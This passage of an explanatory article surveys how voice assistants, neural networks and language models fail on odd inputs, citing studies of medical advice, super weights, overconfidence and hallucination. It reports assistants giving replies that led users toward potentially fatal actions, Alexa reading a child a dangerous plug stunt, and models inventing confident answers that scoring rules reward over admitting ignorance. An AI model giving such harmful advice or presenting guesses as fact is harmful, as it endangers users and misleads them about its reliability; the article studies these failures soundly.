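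Only Siri responded appropriately to "I am having a heart attack", by offering emergency services and nearby hospitals. It did much the same for "My foot hurts", so it evidently wasn't judging how serious the problem was. One of S Voice's replies to "My head hurts" was "It's on your shoulders."

All the assistants could repeat the phrases exactly, so the failures came from interpreting the words rather than recognizing speech. The uneven results suggest that each company had prepared replies for some crises and not for others, though the study did not examine the software. The phrases were also written by researchers, and people in distress may word things differently. A user could at least see that a web search or "I don't know what you mean" was not help. One of S Voice's replies to "I am depressed", "Maybe the weather is affecting you", is closer to an ELIZA remark, because it sounds like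 an answer but offers nothing to act on.

### What people did with medical answers

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) studied how people would act on the assistants' replies. They gave 54 participants written scenarios about medications and emergencies. Participants questioned Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words for up to five minutes per task, then described what they would do. An internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause.

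Participants reported an action in only 168 of 394 tasks. Of those actions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death.

| Assistant | Tasks with no action reported | Potentially harmful actions, out of all actions reported | Potentially fatal actions | Participants' median trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 125 of 136 | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 | 1 |
| Google Assistant | 72 of 129 | 20 of 57 (35%) | 7 | 4 |
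| Siri | 29 of 129 | 27 of 100 (27%) | 18 | 6 |

Alexa led to the fewest harmful actions, mainly because it rarely gave people anything to act on. Participants strongly disliked it for that. They trusted Siri most, although it was involved in two-thirds of the potentially fatal actions. Several said they trusted Siri because it displayed their words and offered a choice of websites. But an assistant can transcribe a request correctly and still misinterpret it.

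One participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid, for chronic back pain and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. and named it after the back pain. A higher threshold is meant to prevent this kind of wrong action. Although Siri plainly announced the alarm, the participant took it as an answer and decided that drinking was safe until 10 o'clock.

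People sometimes drew dangerous conclusions even when an assistant said it didn't know the answer. A participant who wanted to know whether ginseng was safe with Coumadin, a blood thinner, asked Alexa to define each word and then tried "FDA Ginseng". Alexa replied, "Sorry, I don't know that one". The participant concluded that the combination was safe, which the judges rated as potentially fatal.

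Failed attempts also led people to leave out important details. One scenario described an elderly man who clutches his chest and falls. Siri garbled the first description from one participant, who then asked more simply what to do if a guy falls down. The search results were about falls, and nothing on the screen showed that the question had left out the chest pain. The participant planned to keep the man still and check for bleeding.

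Bickmore and colleagues analyzed 44 of the harmful cases. In 24 of them, the participant had begun with a complete and correct question, so careless questioning explains only some of the harm. In seven, the assistant answered such a question with partial information, and the participant acted on it. Users could hardly have noticed this failure, because the information they heard may have been true.

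The scenarios were deliberately beyond what the assistants could do, and the ratings assumed the worst outcome, so the percentages don't measure how often users came to harm in everyday life. Estimates also vary widely by subject. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* cites ten studies of health questions, from vaccines to first aid, in which assistants gave incorrect information between 8% and 86% of the time.

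### A warning that became a suggestion

When no built-in action fitted a request, assistants often looked up an answer on the web, which could also fail. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a "challenge to do". According to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*, she had been doing physical exercises from a video and wanted another. Alexa described a stunt from social media that involves touching a coin to the prongs of a partly inserted plug, which can cause electric shocks and fires. Her mother, who was there, intervened.

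The text came from an article warning parents about the stunt. 9to5Mac's *Amazon responds after Alexa encourages dangerous penny challenge* reports that the article's headline began "Watch Out, Parents" and that, right after the passage Alexa read out, the article told readers not to attempt the stunt. Alexa said it had found the passage on the web and named the site, but a listener could not tell that Alexa had left out a warning.

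The search had worked in a narrow sense, because the girl asked for a challenge and the passage described one. A stricter relevance threshold might not have helped, since relevance is about how well a passage matches a request, not whether its advice is safe for a child. Amazon changed Alexa to stop it from recommending the stunt. When 9to5Mac tried similar requests afterward, one reply was an obviously useless definition of the word "challenge".

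### Language models replace the pipeline

Amazon and Google have since rebuilt their assistants around language models, under the names Alexa+ and Gemini. Developers can give the model a description of the available functions along with the user's request, instead of using a separate classifier. The model then writes either a function call, with the details filled in, or a reply to the user.

This appears to help with unsupported requests. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares Claude Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on Larson and colleagues' requests. Only RoBERTa had been trained on the labeled requests. Claude recognized 85.6% of the unsupported requests, against 58.1% for RoBERTa, and the two were statistically tied at choosing intents. Claude also did better when the researchers turned requests into synthetic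 speech, added heavy noise and had speech recognition software transcribe the result. But on a narrower set of questions about air travel, RoBERTa scored 95.9% to Claude's 84.1%, and it was about a thousand times cheaper and faster. A company with a short list of intents and plenty of examples therefore still has a reason to use the older design.

Even when a system catches 85.6% of unsupported requests, about one in seven gets through. The test also used a fixed list of intents, which a general assistant doesn't have. When a classifier's best score fell below the threshold, the user got an apology that a programmer had written in advance. A language model with no suitable function to call can write its own answer, so the user gets an apology only if the model generates one.

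## Neural networks: noisy inputs, damaged weights and unfamiliar data

Researchers once expected neural networks to handle odd inputs much better than hand-written rules do. In 1986, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton illustrated this in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* with a small network storing facts about two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. They used "graceful degradation" to describe how it handles a faulty question. People have since applied the term to damaged networks and to unfamiliar data, where the evidence is much more mixed.

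### The Jets and the Sharks

The network holds the name, gang, age group, education, marital status and occupation of 27 people. It has a unit for every value, such as "Sharks", "20s" or "burglar", and one more unit for each person. Positive connections run in both directions between a person's unit and the units for that person's facts. Negative connections link values that exclude each other, such as "20s" and "30s", and link the units for different people. To look someone up, a user switches on the units for the facts they know, and activity spreads along the connections to other units.

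*Interactive Activation and Competition*, a handbook chapter for running the model, gives the rule. If the weighted sum *n* of a unit's inputs is positive, the unit's activation *a* changes at each step by

(1 − *a*)*n* − *d*(*a* − *r*),

where *r* is the unit's resting level and *d* is the rate at which it returns there. With *r* = 0 and a constant *n*, the activation settles at *n*/(*n* + *d*). If *d* is 0.1, a total input of 0.1 leads to an activation of 0.5, and an input of 0.4 leads to 0.8. A unit with a slight lead suppresses its rivals, which then suppress it less, so the lead grows. When a user switches on "Sharks" and "20s", the unit for Ken wins because he is the only Shark in his twenties, and it then activates his name and his other facts.

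The network can often find the right person from a partly wrong description. The table in Virtual Labs' *Parallel and distributed processing* lists Art as a single Jet in his forties with a junior high school education, who works as a pusher (a drug dealer). Suppose a user enters all of this correctly except the gang, which they give as "Sharks". Art still matches four of the five facts and nobody else matches more than three, so his unit should become the most active. A program that requires all five facts to match would find nothing.

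But if the user gets the gang right and enters "bookie" as the occupation, the network retrieves Clyde. He is also a single Jet in his forties with a junior high school education, and he is a bookie, so the description fits him perfectly. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that errors do no serious harm "unless they make the probe point to the wrong memory".

How much error an interactive activation and competition network tolerates depends on what else it has stored. Dennis (1997), in *The Interactive Activation and Competition Network*, demonstrates the network's robustness using a shortened list of people. The user describes Rick, a divorced burglar in his thirties who belongs to the Sharks gang, as married. In the full list, Don is a married burglar in his thirties and also a Shark, so the description fits him at least as well as it fits Rick.

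The network also fills in missing facts. The handbook has the reader cut the connections between Lance's unit and "burglar", his actual occupation, and then enter his name. His remaining facts partly activate the units of people who resemble him. Those people are also burglars, so their units together activate "burglar", which is the right answer. McClelland and colleagues noted that such answers can be wrong, although people who are alike in known respects tend to be alike in others. The network would probably get Art wrong. Without his link to "pusher", he most resembles Clyde, a bookie, so the network would tend to label Art a bookie too.

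Nothing marks the filled-in occupation as a guess. It may have a lower activation than a stored fact, but stored facts also differ in activation, as the handbook shows with Ken. When the guess is wrong, the failure is silent and resembles the hallucinations of language models.

### When part of the network breaks

This network would cope badly with damage. Art's unit is the only link between his name and his other facts, so if that unit broke, his name would retrieve nothing. McClelland and colleagues saw the model as a stepping stone to networks that spread each memory over many units. In *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of New Hampshire, Segee (1992) called the assumption that such networks would survive damage "simply not true". Many people had made that assumption because brains survive the loss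 of individual neurons.

Segee studied multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer of units feeds the next, trained to approximate mathematical functions. Losing a single parameter could ruin what the network had learned. The usual argument for graceful degradation assumes that a network adds up many small contributions, but ordinary training does not guarantee that they are small. A network might correctly output 0.3 because one unit contributes 50.2 and another contributes −49.9. Nobody could tell this from the output, but if the second unit fails, the output jumps to 50.2.

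Another design, the radial basis function network, tolerated faults much better. Each of its units responds mainly to inputs near one point, which limits how far the effects of a fault can spread. Segee also found that random faults during training made networks more tolerant. After such training, losing any single weight left the radial basis function network's performance unchanged or improved it. Engineers can therefore build fault tolerance into a network, but they cannot assume that every network has it.

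*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a single weight can matter in a language model with billions of them. The researchers used Llama-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights. They set one weight to zero and, separately, removed 7,000 other large weights, including some larger than the first.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
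|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without one "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. In an example from *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), the intact model completes "my favorite condiment is" with "mustard", while the damaged one prints a string of stray symbols.

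The super weight matters because it lies in an early layer, where it multiplies a value that is already large. The huge product passes unchanged through the later layers and helps to lower the probability of very common tokens, such as "the" and the comma. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next token was "the", at only 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues restored the huge value but left the weight at zero, average accuracy recovered only to about 50%, so the weight must also act in other ways.

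Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found similar weak points in 21 models by switching off the outputs of individual neurons. In one experiment, they asked a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model for the capital of France. With one critical neuron off, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 73.8%. With two off, the probability fell to 45.7%, but "Paris" was still the top choice. With three off, it fell to 0.0005%, behind more than 30,000 other tokens. Checking only the top answer after the second loss would not have shown that losing one more neuron would leave the model unable to answer.

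The number of critical neurons varies widely. Three were enough in Gemma-7B, a Google model, but another DeepSeek model needed 28. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports an even wider range for models that handle both images and text. Disabling five neurons made one model produce nothing except the token that marks the end of a reply, while disabling another model took at least 1,200. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, report dramatic damage from changing fewer than 0.5 weights per million, which could still be about 3,500 weights in a model the size of Llama-7B.

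It is less clear whether every language model has super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the collapse in five models by removing weights at published locations. In five others they removed the largest weights, which had no measurable effect, and they concluded that super weights are not universal. But size was already known to be a poor guide to a weight's importance, because Llama-7B hardly suffered from losing weights larger than its super weight. Two of the five unaffected models were versions of Llama 3.2, and Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons in each of the closely related models they tested. The null result may therefore be due more to the choice of weights than to the models' robustness.

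Subramanian and colleagues also found that some tests can understate the damage. A model that can no longer write a sentence can sometimes still rank four given answers correctly. In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, removing the super weights multiplied perplexity by about 4,400, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

The danger depends on what causes the damage. *Resilience of deep learning applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and Miele, 2024), a review of research on hardware faults, lists radiation and aging among the causes. If a random fault sets one of Llama-7B's weights to zero, the chance that it hits the super weight is about one in seven billion. But engineers often compress a model by rounding all of its weights to save memory, which is sure to affect the important ones. Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding worked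 much better if they kept the few critical values exact.

Repair is also possible, at least in a small model. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch, which recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch spread the weight's function over many connections rather than recreating the weight, which is closer to what the connectionists had in mind.

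### Growing confidence far from the training data

An intact network can still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A cat-and-dog classifier shown a teapot could at least give both labels a probability near 50%. Whether it does depends partly on how it turns scores into probabilities.

The last layer of a classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The *softmax* function converts the logits *z*₁, *z*₂, ... into probabilities:

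*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + ...].

With two classes, the probability of the leading class depends only on the gap *g* between the logits and equals 1/(1 + exp(−*g*)). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 5 gives 99%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of network becomes almost certain about some inputs far from anything in its training data. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive output, the whole network only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds constants.

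Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a growing factor switches some units on or off at first, but there are only finitely many on-off patterns, and the proof shows that the network eventually stays in one of them. After that, every logit changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. Unless the logits of the leading classes change at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit, and the probability of one class approaches 100%.

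Suppose a network has two classes, its added constants are negligible, and it is already in its final pattern. An input with a logit gap of 0.5 gets a confidence of 62%. Multiplying the input by ten raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99%, but adds no evidence about the class. The fixed thresholds used by voice assistants would not help, because the strange input scores higher than many ordinary ones.

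Hein and colleagues then tried this with images of random noise. The median factor by which they had to multiply the pixel values to get 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a classifier trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Most of the enlarged values were outside the range allowed for pixels, and the theorem does not strictly apply within that range. But when they moved the values back into the range, both classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to nearly all the images.

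Outside image files, inputs can exceed their usual range. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a network that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images. If the light is brighter than in any training image, the network might output an extreme voltage. Because it outputs a voltage instead of a class, the failure could be a violent arm movement rather than false certainty about a class.

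Radial basis function networks, which tolerated damage well in Segee's work, also avoid this problem. Far from every training example, all their units output values near zero, so the logits become nearly equal and softmax spreads the probability evenly over the classes. Hein and colleagues considered it an important open problem to get the same guarantee from ordinary neural networks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a partial solution by adding an extra class that outweighs all the real ones far from the training data, so the network in effect classifies the input as "none of these".

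### Drift toward a constant guess

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images but including product reviews, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy or rotated images and sketches of objects that the networks had seen only in photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended to approach one constant answer.

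That answer was close to the best guess someone could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the class proportions in the training data. If 70% of the training photographs show cats and the rest show dogs, the guess for any picture is 70% cat and 30% dog.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through a trained network. The weights respond strongly to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends increasingly on the network's biases, which are constants added regardless of the input. In the cat example, suppose the biases contribute 0.85 to the logit gap and a clear photograph of a cat contributes another 4. The total of 4.85 gives a confidence of 99%. If a strange picture contributes only 0.4, confidence falls to 78%, and if it contributes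 nothing, confidence returns to 70%.

Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number together with a margin of error. On strange inputs the predicted margin grew, as it should for a cautious guess, which showed that the networks' outputs don't all shrink toward zero.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of unusual input. The proof by Hein and colleagues scales up one input without limit, so any signal it contains grows too. Kang and colleagues mostly tested inputs with unfamiliar content but values of ordinary size, and the signal faded. A photograph of a teapot is more like the inputs Kang and colleagues tested, though an image from a camera blinded by the sun may be more like those in the proof. Kang and colleagues stress that they cannot yet say exactly when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

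A network's design also affects how it responds to extreme inputs. Many modern networks, including most language models, contain normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard size. If such a layer comes first, multiplying the input by ten changes almost nothing after it. Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single normalization layer keeps the average output within a fixed limit, however extreme the input. Their proof applies to idealized, infinitely wide networks that have finished training, but small real networks behaved the same way in their tests. Small networks without normalization continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the training data. Even with a limit on its output, a classifier can be 99% confident in a wrong answer, because that takes a logit gap of only about 5.

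Language models also differ in that each token in the vocabulary has a fixed list of numbers, so a user cannot multiply a word's numbers by ten. Strange text is therefore mainly unfamiliar in content or arrangement, and the scaling argument hardly applies to it.

A classifier still gives an answer even where the drift occurs. At 70% cat and 30% dog, the program prints "cat" unless somebody has added a threshold. To address this, Kang and colleagues trained the network to predict the reward for choosing each of ten classes, which was 1 point for a right choice and −4 for a wrong one. It could also abstain for 0 points, so choosing a class was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 80%.

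If the ten classes are equally common, guessing without seeing the image earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best decision without seeing it is to abstain. As inputs became stranger, the predicted rewards drifted toward the average rewards for such blind decisions, and the system abstained more often, signaling its failures. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, so the same drift produced errors without warning. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting system did increasingly better as images became stranger.

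### Random noise and chosen changes

Kang and colleagues found that the drift did not occur with *adversarial examples*, inputs deliberately altered, often very slightly, to make a network go wrong. A network that handles random changes well can still fail on adversarial examples.

This happens because networks add up many small contributions, the same property that was supposed to make them degrade gracefully. Suppose a logit gap depends on 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the gap by only 0.001. If all the pixels change in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the gap typically moves by about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. If every change pushes the gap the same way, it moves by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. A classifier that starts with a gap of 5 therefore hardly reacts to random noise, but coordinated changes of the same size can take the gap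 to −5, making the classifier 99% confident in the wrong class.

Similarly, a model that survives the loss of thousands of other weights can collapse when it loses a single super weight. In both cases, tests with random errors show how a system handles typical errors but give little information about the worst case.

Hein and colleagues measured the difference on their CIFAR-10 classifier. They compared ordinary training with two remedies, both of which trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the ten classes when given noise. One used random noise, and the other used noise that the researchers had altered, within a fixed limit for each pixel, to make the network as confident as possible. The table shows the average confidence in the top class, which would be 10% if the spread were completely even.

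| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on random noise | Trained on chosen noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of photograph | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Chosen noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarially altered photographs | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

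Training on random noise solved the problem for random noise but barely reduced it for chosen noise. Training on chosen noise worked for both, without reducing accuracy on familiar photographs. It also lowered confidence on adversarially altered photographs, which the network had not seen in training. But neither method made any difference on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which are sharp, ordinary pictures of things the classifier has no label for. Such pictures are probably the odd inputs it would encounter most often in use.

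## Language models asked what they do not know

An image classifier with no label for an object still has to choose one of the labels it has. A language model can instead write "I don't know", which researchers call *abstention*. Whether a model abstains when it should depends largely on how its developers train and test it.

### Where invented answers come from

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers use sample replies and various kinds of reward to turn this predictor into an assistant.

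*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact, to both stages of training. For example, if a text begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a date usually comes next, so a pretrained model gives most of the probability to dates. If it has learned nothing about this person's birthday, it may spread that probability evenly over all 365 days. That is a fair way to represent ignorance, but the user never sees the probabilities. The software picks one date, which looks the same to the user whether its probability was 99% or 0.3%.

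Even after post-training, DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, still answered questions when it did not know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked it for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Pretraining tends to make models *calibrated*, meaning that statements they give a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model must make certain errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. In a test where half the statements are valid and half are random errors, the model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of mislabeling statements. A model that has learned nothing about a set of birthdays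 cannot tell true dates from false ones, so it mislabels about half of them, and nearly every date it generates is wrong. By contrast, pretrained models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn.

For facts without a pattern, the number of errors depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats those facts many times.

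A finished system can avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a table of stored answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be about as narrow as an expert system.

Post-training can make a model more likely to say "I don't know" when that is the right reply. This requires some signal inside the model that separates questions it can answer from those it can't, and earlier studies cited by Kalai and colleagues found such signals. But post-training can also teach a model to invent an answer instead. In one common method, people compare replies, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, so an invented answer can get a higher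 reward than an admission of ignorance.

Software outside the model can catch some guesses by asking the same question twice. Suppose the question asks for a day of the year. If the model gives one date a probability of 99%, the two answers will agree about 98% of the time. If it spreads the probability evenly over 365 dates, they will agree about once in 365 tries. The check fails when the model has learned something false, because it then gives the same wrong answer both times.

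### From repetition to invention

Older models often failed in a way that was easier to see. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) deliberately made models run out of facts. They wrote 95 list questions on familiar subjects, each with at most 15 true answers, and prompted models to list 25. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The rings have only five colors (blue, yellow, black, green and red), so there were no true answers for the other 20 places.

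The researchers labeled each item as correct, repeated or hallucinated. They considered repetition and hallucination fallbacks for a model whose knowledge has run out. They placed degenerate text between the two. It repeats a pattern with small changes, as in a list of web addresses that differ only in the last letter.

The clearest comparison came from Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. The smallest models mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones gave more correct answers and repeated less, but they also hallucinated more. Longer training had a similar effect. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated items after its first few billion tokens, then hallucinated more later in training. Post-training on instructions generally made models repeat even less and hallucinate even more.

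The demand for 25 answers was artificial, so Ivgi and colleagues also tried prompts that didn't specify a number. With these prompts, larger Pythia models produced fewer repetitions than smaller ones (an average of 9.7, compared with 16.4) but more hallucinations (6.2, compared with 2.9).

Another test used 100 list questions from an existing collection, with the subjects replaced by made-up names. One prompt asked for 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, an artist who doesn't exist, so every title in the reply had to be invented. Hallucinations accounted for about 15% of the answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion weights, and over 30% of those from larger ones. None of the Pythia models abstained. A reader can tell that something has gone wrong when the same title appears 20 times, but has to look the titles up if the reply lists 25 different, plausible ones.

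Within a single reply, the order was reversed, with models usually starting with correct items, moving on to hallucinations and ending in repetition. Repetition tends to continue because each copy of a phrase makes another more likely. In biographies of little-known people, the change was gradual. Ivgi and colleagues measured repetition by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its length. Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8, whereas biographies by weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

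A standard remedy for repetition is to pick among likely tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. With more randomness, Pythia-12B repeated itself less but hallucinated more. It also lost some correct answers, since a correct token with a probability of 51% is now passed over almost half the time.

Ivgi and colleagues then told post-trained models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they had no more. Nearly all hallucinated more than before. Showing pretrained models a few finished lists worked somewhat better, and the Llama models often moved on to a new list instead of inventing items.

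The evidence for the shift from repetition to hallucination is strong, because the shift appeared in several model families and two kinds of task. Where degenerate text falls in the order is less certain, because the researchers found such text hard to define and measured it only indirectly. The post-trained version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was an exception. It often stopped early or changed the subject, so it produced fewer items of every kind, but the share of hallucinations among those items hardly changed.

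### Fewer evasions and more wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, followed the same change over a longer period. They tested 32 models from three families, including OpenAI's models from the first GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023). The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about the largest city near a given town, science questions, and jobs such as reformatting a schedule. They asked each question in 15 wordings and sorted the roughly 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

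Later models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. Zhou and colleagues measured this change with the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Suppose an old model gives 40 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 evasions, and its successor gives 60, 36 and 4. The successor is more accurate, but the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct rises from 33% (20 of 60) to 90% (36 of 40).

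Many of the older models' avoidant responses were irrelevant text rather than cautious refusals, but nobody could have mistaken that text for an answer. Post-training removed this accidental warning and added too few deliberate ones to replace it. Models also did not consistently avoid harder questions more often, so users could not rely on them to decline the hardest ones.

The models also got easy questions wrong. No Llama model got 60% of the easiest questions right in any of the five tasks, after a correction for lucky guesses in the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. A person who has watched a model add two 50-digit numbers will reasonably trust it with "Add 3913 and 92", and may not notice when it gets that wrong.

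In a second experiment, people judged whether the models' answers were correct, and Futurism reports that they misjudged between 10% and 40% of them. They did best on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking takes little knowledge. They often accepted wrong answers to harder questions, even though they could tell that the questions were hard. Most participants were not experts, and specialists might do better in their own fields, but people often ask a chatbot because they are not specialists. According to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or consider the system's judgment better than their own.

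The study did not cover models that reason at length before answering or use tools such as web search. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those examples show that the problem persisted, but not how common it still was.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. Of ten influential tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

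Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers, the scores are

- 1 for a correct answer,
- 0 for abstaining,
- −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer.

With a confidence threshold of *t*, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. Answering with 80% confidence earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, but answering with 60% confidence loses 0.6. The image classifier that Kang and colleagues trained to abstain followed the same rule, since its penalty of 4 points corresponds to a threshold of 80%. If *t* is zero, there is no penalty, so any guess with a chance of being right has a positive expected score.

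As with the voice assistants, the right threshold depends on the stakes. A single learned level of caution will be wrong for either a pub quiz or questions about drug doses, but a model that adjusts to the stated penalty can do well on both.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects the choice of a remedy. They gave four leading models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They then added a consistency check: the model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

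| Model | Check | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| | Yes | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | No | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| | Yes | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | No | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| | Yes | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| | Yes | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut GPT-5's errors by about two-thirds but lowered its accuracy by 7 points. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. If each wrong answer loses a point, all four score higher with the check, and GPT-5's score rises from 5 to 28 out of 100.

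The less reliable of two models can also have the higher accuracy. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than the later GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no consistency check, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always printed "I don't know" would have done.

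These results show that a remedy can look worthwhile under one scoring rule and not under another. New scoring rules would probably also change how companies train their models, because companies compete on test scores, but these results do not show that. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how serious a mistake would be for them. A model that responds well to a stated penalty may still misjudge the stakes in an ordinary conversation.

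### Diseases and festivals that don't exist

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a more recent test that uses questions about invented subjects. Jung and Gonen built more than 62,000 names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked 23 models about all or a sample of the rest. Some questions were about whether the thing existed, and others presupposed that it did.

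The table shows how often some of the models failed to abstain when asked about invented terms. On the first question, a model failed to abstain if it neither denied nor doubted that the term exists.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 10.9% | 50.9% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
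| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

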